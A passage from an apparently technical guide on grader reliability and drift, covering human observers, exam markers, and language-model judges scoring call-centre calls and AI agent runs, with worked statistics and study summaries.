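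Training often makes graders more severe. Thampy and colleagues describe a trial by Weitz and colleagues in which doctors scored films of 242 students. Those who had attended a 90-minute workshop gave lower scores than the others but were no more accurate. Something similar may explain the most favourable result in the asthma trial. The expert panel had failed the borderline performance, and examiners who had been through the session were more likely to fail it too. But they were also more likely to fail the good one, which the panel had passed:

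| | Control group (84) | Session group (87) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the borderline performance | 18 (21%) | 32 (37%) | 2.13 |
| Failed the good performance | 5 (6%) | 10 (11%) | 2.05 |

The odds of a fail (fails divided by passes) roughly doubled for both films. A general increase in severity would produce this pattern, even without any improvement in telling weak work from good. The numbers in the second row are too small to show whether that is what happened, and Yeates and colleagues did not find that difference significant. They interpret the first row as evidence that the session clarified the pass mark. Even if it did, the panel's verdict is disputable, because its 11 experts' scores for the borderline performance ranged from 10 to 21, with an average of 15.

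If a session changes the rubric, better agreement may have little to do with the discussion. Wilby and Diab (2016), in *Key challenges for implementing a Canadian-based objective structured clinical examination (OSCE)*, describe a pharmacy exam in Qatar. In its first year, the intraclass correlation was 0.77 for the detailed scores and only 0.48 for the overall ones. The organisers then gave assessors more practice and simplified the overall scale, and agreement improved. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped.

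A developer can test whether the rewritten rubric or the discussion improved agreement by giving the rubric to a few graders who missed the session. If these graders agree with each other on new transcripts as closely as the participants do, the new wording was probably enough. If only the participants agree, they may be relying on something they said in the meeting and never wrote down. New graders and model judges that work only from the written rubric will lack that information.

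## Drift: how graders and standards change over time

Drift is a change over time in how graders score the same performance. Graders who agree at the end of a calibration session may score the same transcript differently three months later. Drift matters most when comparing scores from different dates, because a rise can come from better agents or more lenient grading, and the scores alone don't show which.

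| What changes | Does agreement between graders fall? | How to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| One grader's severity | Usually, if graders share transcripts | Compare the grader with colleagues or with reference transcripts |
| The whole group's standard | No | Have the group re-score old transcripts without knowing their age |
| The written rubric | Not necessarily | Score the same transcripts under both versions |
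| The model judge or its prompt | Only if someone else also scores the transcripts | Run both versions on the same transcripts |

If eight graders gradually stop penalising curt replies together, the average score will rise but they will agree as often as before, so a manager who watches only the agreement figures won't notice the change.

### Observers who thought nobody was checking

Around 1970, psychologists studying children's behaviour often had students watch a child and write down a code for each action. They usually tested these observers during training or at announced checks, and assumed they worked just as well the rest of the time. Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, secretly checked observers who thought nobody could check them, and all of them became less accurate. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence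 On Observer Reliability*, reported that the average drop in that study was 25 percentage points on the first day, and tried to prevent similar drops.

Taplin and Reid had 18 students code a film of three mothers and their children, one five-minute segment a day. The students trained until they matched a reference coding on at least 70% of entries for two days running. The researchers then told a third of them that nobody would check their work any more, a third that there would be a few announced checks, and a third that someone would later check a random 20% of their sheets. In fact, the researchers compared everyone's work with the reference.

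On the first day after training, the students' average agreement with the reference fell from 81% to 65%. It fell in all three groups and then stayed fairly level. The possibility of a random check made no significant difference, though six students per group may have been too few to detect a modest one. Students who expected announced checks did better on check days and worse on the days around them.

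Some of the 16 points may be unrelated to checking. During training, the experimenter helped each student code two people in a segment before testing her on three others in it, and this help stopped when training ended. Segments also varied in complexity, and students matched the reference less often on the more complex ones (a correlation of −0.52). But neither explains the improvement on announced days, which the other two groups did not show.

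The sharpest drop comes from a very small pilot. Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, trained two students to record the behaviour of preschool children, then told them that they would each watch a different child and that nobody could check their accuracy. In fact, for part of each day, both were watching the same child without knowing it. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% on the next, and never rose above 42% in the following nine days. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, agreed on 57% to 66% of entries on ordinary days and on 76% and 72% at the two checks. These four students happened to attend a psychology lecture that described an earlier experiment of this kind. They looked surprised, did much better that afternoon, and slipped back the next day.

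A larger study with a simpler code found a much smaller effect. In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman had 16 students record nine kinds of disruptive behaviour in nursery-school videos. They agreed on 68% of the behaviour they recorded when they knew they were being checked and on 64% when they didn't. Agreement also rose from about 61% to 69% over the six days of recording, probably because the students were still learning the code.

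These sudden drops look more like graders taking less care than gradually changing their standards. They still matter for measuring drift, because agreement in an announced calibration session may be well above agreement in everyday grading. A team that compares the two could mistake a gap that existed from the start for drift.

### Groups with their own conventions

Observers also adapt to whoever is checking them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), by Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, two assessors used slightly different versions of the same coding scheme. When observers knew which assessor would check their work, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other, evidently because they had adjusted their criteria. Graders who know which manager will review a transcript could do the same, and the manager would then overestimate how widely the team shares his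 or her standard.

Wildman's students worked in pairs. Partners agreed on 70% of the behaviour they recorded, while students from different pairs who had trained in the same way agreed on 62%. Half of the pairs had learned the code from a graduate student whose scores served as the standard, and the other half had worked it out for themselves. Agreement was 66% in both halves, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. If a researcher had sent those pairs to one classroom and the rest to another, the researcher could have mistaken the difference between observers for a difference between the children.

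Feedback can move a pair of graders further from the standard. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, pairs who were told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more, but matched the reference coding less and less. Pairs who were also told how they compared with the reference improved on both measures, and pairs who got no feedback declined on both. A call centre that praises graders for matching each other, and never compares them with anything else, is giving the kind of feedback that lowered accuracy in the study.

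Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) had three groups of four observers code classroom videos for 22 days to test three circumstances that might inflate agreement. Agreement was considerably higher when observers knew when they were being checked and by whom, when no experimenter was in the room to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within a group rather than across groups. Many calibration meetings share at least the first and last of these features. A better estimate of everyday agreement would come from graders on different teams who score the same transcript without knowing that anyone else has it.

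### Exam graders over days and years

Exam boards have studied drift with much larger samples. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each grader's severity on the same scale as the quality of the work. For a pass/fail criterion, it can be written as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = q_n - d_i - s_{jt}$$

where $P$ is the chance of a pass, $q_n$ is the quality of transcript $n$, $d_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$, and $s_{jt}$ is the severity of grader $j$ in period $t$. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. If a grader's severity rises by 0.5, a transcript that had an even chance of passing now has a 38% chance. For scales with more than two scores, the model has one such equation for each step from a score to the next.

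The model can show that Priya has become stricter than Tom, but it can show that both have become stricter only if the data link the earlier and later periods, for example through transcripts that the graders scored in both. Suppose there is no such link, and in June every transcript is one unit better and every grader is one unit more severe. The two changes cancel in the formula, so the predicted scores are the same as if nothing had changed.

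*The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Congdon and McQueen, 2000) reports on 16 graders who marked the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days and, at the end, marked the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. A single correction for each grader, based on the whole period, would therefore have been wrong on many days.

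Graders' accuracy and use of the scale can change over time, as well as their severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the marking of a 2002 US exam in English literature and found that some graders became more or less accurate as the marking went on, while others began to use certain scores more or less often. A tired grader who starts giving nearly every essay a middling score might keep the same average but no longer separate good essays from bad ones, so a chart of average scores would not show the problem.

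Individual graders are hard to predict over several years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the graders of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that neither their severity nor their consistency was stable. Correcting this year's scores with last year's severity estimates may therefore add errors.

The overall effect of drift can still be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay graders became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company is paid to score exams, so it has an interest in this result, but drifts in opposite directions tend to cancel when an exam adds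 up many scores.

Drift is less likely to cancel out when one essay makes up much of the score. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used a re-scoring of the first year's papers from a US state exam to separate changes in the graders from changes in the pupils. The writing test had a single essay. Correcting for the graders changed how the exam classified pupils' proficiency, although the graders had not become uniformly stricter or more lenient across grades and subjects. Agent benchmarks with a pass mark face the same risk, because a small drift can change whether runs near the mark pass.

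### Criteria that change as people read

Graders often change their standards for a good reason. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who were building automatic graders for language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide on the criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. This casts doubt on any plan to write a complete rubric before reading any transcripts.

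Suppose one criterion in Priya's rubric is that the agent "gives the customer a clear answer". After scoring forty transcripts, she reads one in which the agent answers clearly but mentions a cancellation fee only in the last line of a long message. She decides that an answer isn't clear if the customer is likely to miss the cost. This is a better reading of the criterion, but it also applies to the forty transcripts she has already scored. Unless she writes the new rule down and rechecks those forty, she will have graded the early transcripts more leniently than the later ones.

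Other changes have no such reason. A mediocre run can look good after a dozen terrible ones. One way to distinguish the two kinds of change is to ask the grader to state the change as a rule that a colleague could apply. Another is to mix some early transcripts with later ones and have her score them all again in random order. If she has learned a rule, she will apply it to both. If she was reacting to the contrast with previous runs, she will have no rule to state, and the difference between her scores for early and late transcripts should mostly disappear.

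A sensible rule can still be suspect because of when it appeared, like the category of "right" answers that the IRS added in 1989. A criterion that a developer rewrites after learning which agent fails it is suspect for the same reason. The simplest protection is to let graders revise the rubric freely on one set of transcripts, then score a new set without changing the wording. If they find a new kind of fault in the second set, they can report it separately and add it to the next version of the rubric.

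### Repeating, replacing and editing a model judge

A model judge that reads each transcript in a fresh session doesn't get tired or pick up habits from colleagues. Its severity should stay the same as long as the model, prompt and settings don't change. Individual verdicts can still vary, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, a server may process requests in batches of different sizes, and the resulting rounding differences can change a borderline verdict.

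This variation limits what a comparison of two versions can show. Suppose a judge scores 200 runs, and 50 of them are so close that it passes each with a probability of one half. The pass rate then varies between repeats with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{200} = 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the difference between two repeats has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the pass rate falls by two points after an update, the update may have changed nothing. Scoring the runs several times with each version would reduce this noise. It would not reveal a bias that both versions share.

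Replacing the judge can have a much larger effect. In iOSWorld, the test of agents on a simulated iPhone, GPT-5.4's pass rate as a judge was 20 points below the human graders', while GPT-5.4 Mini's was within 11 points of theirs. A developer who upgraded from the smaller model to the larger one would therefore have seen agents' scores fall by at least nine points, even though the agents hadn't changed.

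Small prompt edits and changes to the judge's input deserve the same suspicion. The switch to single screenshots, for example, more than doubled the iOSWorld judge's wrongly accepted criteria. Shortening long tool results before judging also changes the judge in effect, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

Developers should avoid model names that automatically point to the newest version. Before switching models, they can run the old and new judges on the same few hundred transcripts and count the disagreements in each direction. They need to do this while the old model is still available, because its provider can withdraw it.

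### Separating drift from improvement

Suppose an agent's average score rises from 80 in March to 84 in June. To find out how much of the rise comes from improvement in the agent, graders re-score a random sample of the March transcripts in June, without knowing which transcripts are from March. The sample now averages 83.

| | Scored in March | Scored in June |
|---|---|---|
| March transcripts | 80 | 83 |
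| June transcripts | – | 84 |

The transcripts in the first row are the same, so the three-point rise there is drift. The June column uses one standard for both months, and it shows a one-point improvement.

Both estimates have a margin of error. Suppose graders scored 400 transcripts in each month, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and re-scored 100 of those from March. If the change on a re-scored transcript has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the drift is 8/√100 = 0.8, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 to 4.6 points. The improvement is less certain because it also depends on which runs were in each month's sample. Its standard error is a little over one point, so its 95% interval is about −1 to 3 points. The developer can be fairly confident that grading became more lenient but can't yet say that the agent improved.

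The method depends on several precautions:

- Someone removes dates, version numbers and old scores, and mixes the March transcripts with new ones. Otherwise graders may treat them as a test, and the observer experiments suggest that they would then grade differently.
- The sample is random. If it consists of transcripts with unusually low scores, many will score higher the second time simply because some of the low scores were accidents.
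- Graders apply the company policies that were in force in March. An agent that correctly quoted a 30-day return period in March should not fail because the period is now 14 days.
- Nobody re-scores a transcript that he or she is likely to remember.

Human graders can't fill in the empty cell in the table, because nobody can grade in June exactly as they did in March. A developer who still has the old model judge can fill it in by running that judge on the June transcripts. If the old judge gives them 82, the agent improved by two points under the old standard and by one under the new. In that case, the new judge is three points more lenient than the old one on the March transcripts but only two points more lenient on the June ones, so subtracting a fixed number from its scores would not reproduce the old judge's.

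### Hidden reference transcripts and control charts

Re-scoring old transcripts twice a year leaves drift undetected for months. To catch it sooner, organisations that score exams often mix work that experts have already scored into graders' normal work. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how these organisations compare graders' scores with the experts', and then retrain graders who do badly, re-score their work or dismiss them. For agent runs, each reference transcript needs an agreed score on every criterion, and new transcripts need to be added regularly so that graders don't start recognising them.

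A control chart shows whether a grader's scores on reference transcripts have changed by more than chance would explain. Each week, someone subtracts the reference scores from the grader's scores and plots the average difference. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 6 points and the grader grades nine reference transcripts a week, the weekly average has a standard error of 2 points. The usual limits of three standard errors are then 6 points above and below the grader's normal average difference.

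Such limits catch a sudden large change but are slow to catch drift. If the grader becomes 3 points more lenient, each week has only about a 7% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm takes 15 weeks on average. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. If $z_t$ is the average difference in week $t$, measured from the grader's normal level and divided by its standard error, the chart for growing leniency is

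$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and a second chart with the sign of $z_t$ reversed watches for growing severity. With an alarm at 5, the first chart detects the same 3-point shift after about six weeks on average, and the pair give slightly fewer false alarms than the ordinary limits.

If only Tom's chart moves, Tom's grading has probably changed. If every grader's chart moves in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a change to the rubric, a meeting that changed how everyone interprets it, or a new batch of reference transcripts with badly chosen scores. Experts' standards can drift too, so a second panel should occasionally re-score the reference transcripts without seeing the old scores.

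### Re-scoring after a change to the rubric

When a team rewrites a criterion, it should rescore a random sample of old transcripts under the new wording before it publishes new results. If the team recorded a separate verdict for each criterion, it only needs to rescore the one that changed. The same graders should also rescore part of the sample under the old wording, so that the team can distinguish the effect of the new wording from any change in the graders since the first scoring.

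Suppose that 90% of the March runs met a criterion when graders first scored them. When graders rescore the same runs in June, 88% meet it under the old wording and 79% under the new. Changes in how the graders apply the criterion account for two points of the fall, and the new wording accounts for nine. The team can show both rates for the overlap period and start a new line on its chart at the date the wording changed.

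Adding nine points to all later scores to keep a single line may not make them comparable with earlier ones. O'Leary and Kent, two of the psychologists behind the observer experiments, warned against a similar shortcut in 1973. The differences they found between groups of observers were large enough to distort an experiment's results, and too unstable for a fixed correction. A new wording can also affect agents unequally. If it penalises fees mentioned late in a message, a wordy agent may lose twenty points, while one that writes short messages may lose none.

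## Language models as graders of customer-service conversations

A call centre that uses a model judge can score every call instead of a small sample. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, does this with a system from OpenAI. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s report of 8 October 2026 on the system and the company's reply. The system checks more than 50 aspects of each call and gives it a percentage score. Managers receive pass and fail results and use them to analyse employees' performance.

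With that many criteria, even an accurate judge makes mistakes on many calls. If it wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a representative has met, and these errors are independent, about 40% of faultless calls (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) get at least one false fail. The average score across all faultless calls falls by only one point, so a manager who looks at averages will hardly notice.

### Sampling error and shared bias

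Human reviewers typically grade less than 5% of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. With so few calls, luck has a large effect on a representative's score. Suppose someone takes 400 calls in a month and handles 90% of them well, and a reviewer grades 20 at random without making any mistakes. The standard error of the month's pass rate is

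$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20}\left(1 - \frac{20}{400}\right)} = 6.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

A judge that scores all 400 calls removes this error but makes its own mistakes. If it wrongly fails one in twenty good calls, the measured pass rate is 85.5% instead of 90% every month. Over a year, the reviewer's sample grows to 240 calls and its standard error shrinks to 1.9 points, while the judge's score is still 4.5 points too low.

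A single model judge applies the same biases to every call. If it is harsher on people with certain names or ways of speaking, the ranking of representatives changes, and scoring more calls won't correct it. Human reviewers are also biased, but their biases differ and partly cancel out if several reviewers score each representative's calls.

### Verdicts that change with irrelevant details

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the call-centre software company Observe.AI tested for this kind of bias. They took 3,000 real transcripts, made altered copies, and had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the representative greeted the customer. Some copies changed the representative's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others added background information, such as past scores or the customer's status, or changed how politely or formally the representative spoke.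 They then counted how often two versions of the same conversation got different verdicts.

| What differed between versions | Verdicts that flipped, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |
| Ethnicity, shown by name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Religion, shown by name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
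| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Religion, shown by name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, shown by name only | 6.0% |
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |

The last row matters because models sometimes change their verdicts by chance. Chance could explain more than half of the flips for gender, but not most of those for coaching notes. The share of flips that chance could explain also varies between models. DeepSeek R1 flipped 10.9% of its verdicts when a detail changed and 9.0% when it scored the same transcript again. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on a repeated transcript but still flipped 10.6% when a detail changed, so a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still react to details it should ignore.

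Flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to discard altered copies whose meaning had changed. It rejected about 20% of the copies about ethnicity and religion, possibly including some of those most likely to flip its own verdicts. Larger models generally flipped fewer verdicts, but accuracy was a poor predictor of flip rate. GPT-5 mini on a low reasoning setting and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched human labels about equally often (81% and 79%), but flipped 6.3% and 10.6% of verdicts respectively. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a centre would need to repeat the test on its current model.

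A flip rate doesn't show which group the flips favour. If changing the representative's gender flips 68 verdicts in 1,000, and 60 of those flips favour men, the men's pass rate is 5.2 points higher than the women's. Some flips may also be correct. The researchers treat the strength of an apology as irrelevant to the verdict, but if a criterion asks whether the representative showed empathy, "I see" and a heartfelt apology arguably deserve different answers.

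The only remedy they tried was adding fairness instructions to the prompt. Across eight models, this reduced the flip rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The effect ranged from a 4.2-point reduction for Llama 4 Maverick to a 0.3-point increase for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A centre can simply leave coaching notes and past scores out of the prompt. Developers who grade agent runs can likewise hide the agent's name, version and earlier scores from the judge. Phrases that suggest a representative's ethnicity are harder to remove because they are part of the conversation. A centre can make altered copies of its own calls, as the researchers did, and count how many of the model's judgments flip in each direction.

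### People and judges on the same voice conversations

In the fairness study, the models graded human representatives. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as graders of AI agents that talk to customers. Three people scored 242 conversations about retail orders and telecom faults, which took roughly 24 to 36 minutes each. The models used the same rubric. The agents had either no description of the customer, a fixed description, or one inferred during the conversation.

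The table shows average scores across the three configurations. The human scores come from one of the three graders.

| Measure | Telecom: person | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: person | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency: turns needed divided by turns taken | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Share of necessary confirmations that the agent requested | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
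| Accuracy on details such as order numbers | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Share of requested confirmations that were necessary | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Share of irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Goals achieved after a speech recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

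People and judges gave similar averages for turn efficiency and for whether the agent requested the necessary confirmations. The three people also agreed fairly well with each other on these two measures, but much less on recovery from errors. For telecom agents with a fixed customer description, the three people counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 recovery turns. When people differ that much, comparing a judge with one person is a poor test of the judge, and the rubric probably needs a clearer rule for when a recovery starts and ends.

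The people were far more lenient than the judges on irreversible actions, such as cancellations and plan changes. A high score on this measure means that the agent got the customer's confirmation before acting. All three people gave the telecom agents averages of at least 0.79 in every configuration, while both judges' averages were about 0.2. Singh and colleagues describe the people as stricter on safety, but these scores show the opposite.

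The researchers' explanation fits that reading. Transferring a customer with a locked SIM card to a human is the safe choice, but the judges sometimes penalised the agent for not finishing the task. If so, the rubric should state when a transfer counts as a success. All three people may also have overlooked missing confirmations. The averages can't settle this, so someone would have to reread the disputed conversations.

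Comparing averages can also hide disagreement, as the IRS and GAO found when they scored the same 577 test calls in 1989. Singh and colleagues compared only averages, yet they suggest adjusting a judge's scores separately for each measure. For irreversible actions in telecom, this would multiply the judge's average by about five to match the human grader's, but the judge might still be failing the wrong conversations.

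They see more promise for such corrections in retail, where the judges' averages on ten measures had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with the person's. Much of that correlation comes from one measure, the number of recovery turns, which averages around 2 while the other nine all average below 1. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.76.

The researchers also report that most differences between people and judges were stable across the three configurations. This suggests that the judges grade different batches of conversations similarly. But the configurations changed what the agent knew about the customer, so the result doesn't show how a reworded prompt would affect the judges.

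### What a transcript leaves out

A text transcript usually omits long silences, interruptions and overlapping speech. If a representative says "Let me check" and then "Thank you for waiting", the text looks the same whether the customer waited ten seconds or four minutes. Singh and colleagues plan to add audio and timestamps to their evaluation for this reason. A centre that stays with text could at least mark how long each pause lasted and where two people spoke at once.

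Transcription can also introduce errors. In the voice conversations, speech recognition often got names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses wrong. Some telecom customers gave their phone number in exactly the format the agent had requested, but the agent misheard it and they had to repeat it. These errors were real faults in the service, because the agent acted on what it had misheard. In a call between two people, the same error may exist only in the transcript. A judge could then fail a representative for reading back a wrong order number when the representative had read it correctly, and a reviewer would need the recording to find out.

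### A rule for admitting a model as a grader

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, needed graders for 17,930 turns of conversation between a GPT-4o agent and people who were thinking about their careers. Their graders labelled each turn with codes, for instance whether the agent gave advice. A call centre could choose a model judge in the same way:

1. Two people coded the same 40 turns, compared the results and revised the definitions.
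2. They coded 200 new turns independently, half by the agent and half by participants.
3. For each code, the turns on which they agreed became the answer key.
4. Four models received the definitions and some worked examples, then coded the remaining turns without seeing the key.
5. A model qualified for a code if its agreement with the key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people.

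The researchers measured agreement with kappa for nearly all the codes. They fixed the rule before looking at any scores, so they could not relax it for a model they wanted to use. They preferred one mid-priced model wherever it qualified.

That model, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, qualified for ten of the twelve codes. It failed on "challenge", where the agent raises a doubt the participant had not, and on "insight", where participants draw a conclusion about themselves from experience. Both codes are rare, and both require the grader to decide whose idea something was. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, qualified for both. One of the study's main findings depends on the "challenge" code. The agent challenged participants in only about 1% of turns, although one of its two prompts told it to ask "gently challenging" questions.

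The rule is easier to meet than it looks. The answer key leaves out every turn on which the two people disagreed, so the models graded an easier set than the people did. The minimum score is also lower when the people agree less. On challenge, the two people had a kappa of only 0.34, so a model needed just 0.29. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85 on challenge but only 0.50 on insight, where the minimum was 0.49.

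Rare codes also leave few examples to test on. The two people's figures for the challenge code imply that they both saw a challenge in only about two of the 100 agent turns, so one more mistake by the model could have changed its kappa a lot. Even for common codes, the margin of 0.05 is small compared with chance variation. If half of the turns have a code, a kappa of 0.80 measured on 100 turns has a standard error of about 0.06.

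A call centre could tighten the rule by having a third person settle disputed items instead of dropping them, and by adding examples of rare faults, such as a skipped identity check. It could also set a minimum level of agreement between people. A criterion that falls below it needs rewriting before anyone tests a model on it. Testing each criterion separately is still a good idea, since neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 was closer to the human scores on every measure in the voice study.

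### Challenging an automated score

Scoring errors can cost call-centre workers money. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of respondents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that rates the sentiment of a call. The union representatives said these ratings can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%, which would be £100 on a monthly bonus of £250.

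Some workers saw their scores fall after the software arrived and could not find out why. Developers and managers usually told them that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also reacted to accents and could put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage, but they couldn't check because the scoring criteria were unclear to workers. The fairness study partly supports the concern about ways of speaking, since phrases that suggested the customer-service representative's ethnicity changed more verdicts than names alone. But it tested language models on text, so it can't show how voice-analysis software treats accents.

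In some of the eight centres, workers can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others this is difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about the software seemed less negative where workers could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from interviews, and employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. A review also depends on what the manager knows, and many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the software worked. A manager who doesn't know which criterion a call failed can only replace the score with a general impression.

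An anonymous employee at Co-op Legal Services told the *Guardian* that the system created distrust and differed from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". A whistleblower called it "oppressive and dystopian". The company rejected that description and, as Rose reports, said that reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards consistent and coach staff, and that human judgement remains central. It also said that it had received no formal complaints about the system and that a recent staff survey had not mentioned it negatively. Neither side gave figures for how often the system's scores match a human listener's scores for the same call.

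To get that figure, a centre also needs people to rescore a random sample of calls, because challenges, like rebuttals at the IRS, mostly correct scores that are too low. Representatives can point out errors the sample misses if the centre publishes the criteria and shows them the passage behind each failed criterion.

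## AI agent runs graded criterion by criterion

Benchmark designers often publish how often a model judge and a person give the same verdict on the same record, a figure that is missing for the Co-op Legal Services system. Three benchmarks from 2026 report this for rubrics that divide a run into separate criteria. iOSWorld tests agents on a simulated iPhone, MM-ToolSandBox tests agents that must act on pictures a user sends them, and Agent-ValueBench tests which of two conflicting values an agent's behaviour favours. Their main agreement figures all lie between 86% and 92%, but these figures measure different things.

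### Reading a whole run or one step at a time

The main judge in iOSWorld reads a whole run at once. Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that reads one step at a time. For each step, it received one screenshot and the agent's action and reasoning, then listed the criteria the agent had now satisfied. A program combined the lists, and a criterion that passed at any step stayed passed. Both judges graded the 128 runs that people had graded, with 1,094 criteria in total.

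| Compared with people | Whole-run judge | Step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whole runs | 89% (kappa 0.77) | 80% (kappa 0.61) |
| Agreement on single criteria | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 81% (kappa 0.51) |
| Criteria that the judge passed and people failed | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria that the judge failed and people passed | 69 | About 20 |

The figure of 20 is an estimate based on the published agreement rate. On average, the step-by-step judge passed 83% of a run's criteria, while human graders passed 70%. In total, human graders marked about 360 criteria as failed, and the step-by-step judge passed roughly half of those.

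The any-step rule makes such errors likely because one mistaken pass is final. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion on a share $f$ of steps, and that its errors are independent. After $n$ steps, the chance that the criterion has passed is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, took 34 steps per task on average. If the judge's errors were independent, an error rate of 2% per step would lead it to pass half of the unmet criteria. Consecutive screenshots look alike, so the errors are not independent, and the actual error rate per step was probably higher.

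A single screenshot can also show progress on a task that the agent never finishes. In one iOSWorld run, an agent correctly reported a ride's fare and arrival time but stopped at the "Request" button without booking it. A judge that sees only the screen with the trip details could easily credit the booking. Jang and colleagues attribute the higher scores in general to the fact that evidence on any one screen is enough, so partial progress can count as success.

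The agent's reasoning may also have contributed. The step-by-step judge saw it, while the whole-run judge received screenshots, actions and the final answer, with instructions that did not include the reasoning. If an agent writes "the alarm is now set", the step-by-step judge has a reason to pass it even if the alarm isn't set. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of how much of the run each judge saw.

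The any-step rule suits some criteria and not others:

| Invented criterion | Steps that decide it |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the restaurant's page | Any one step |
| The booking is for 7 PM | The last step that affects the booking |
| The agent messages nobody except Leo | Every step |
| The note gives the difference between the order total and the card charge | Several steps together |

A rubric could state this for each criterion so that the program combining the verdicts uses the right rule. Step-by-step reading is still worth keeping, because the step-by-step judge overlooked far fewer criteria that the agent had met. It could point to the step where each criterion seems to be met, and a second judge could check whether anything later undid it. Jang and colleagues did not test this combination. They kept the whole-run judge, which was practical because their runs had at most 50 steps.

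The whole-run judge was also somewhat lenient. It passed about 22% of the criteria that people had failed, so someone who uses it to find an agent's faults will miss about that share of them. It failed only about 9% of the criteria that people had passed. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge has no strong bias, and it did make nearly as many wrong fails (69) as wrong passes (79). But people passed about twice as many criteria as they failed, which gave the judge about twice as many chances to make a wrong fail.

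### Four graders, but one per run

Jang and colleagues infer that people judge single criteria more consistently than whole iOSWorld runs, although only one person graded each run. They base this on the judge's kappa with each person, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on whole runs but only from 0.67 to 0.72 on single criteria. They may be right, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because each whole-run kappa comes from 26 to 47 verdicts and each criterion kappa from at least 217. The person with the 0.92 kappa differed from the judge on one run out of 27.

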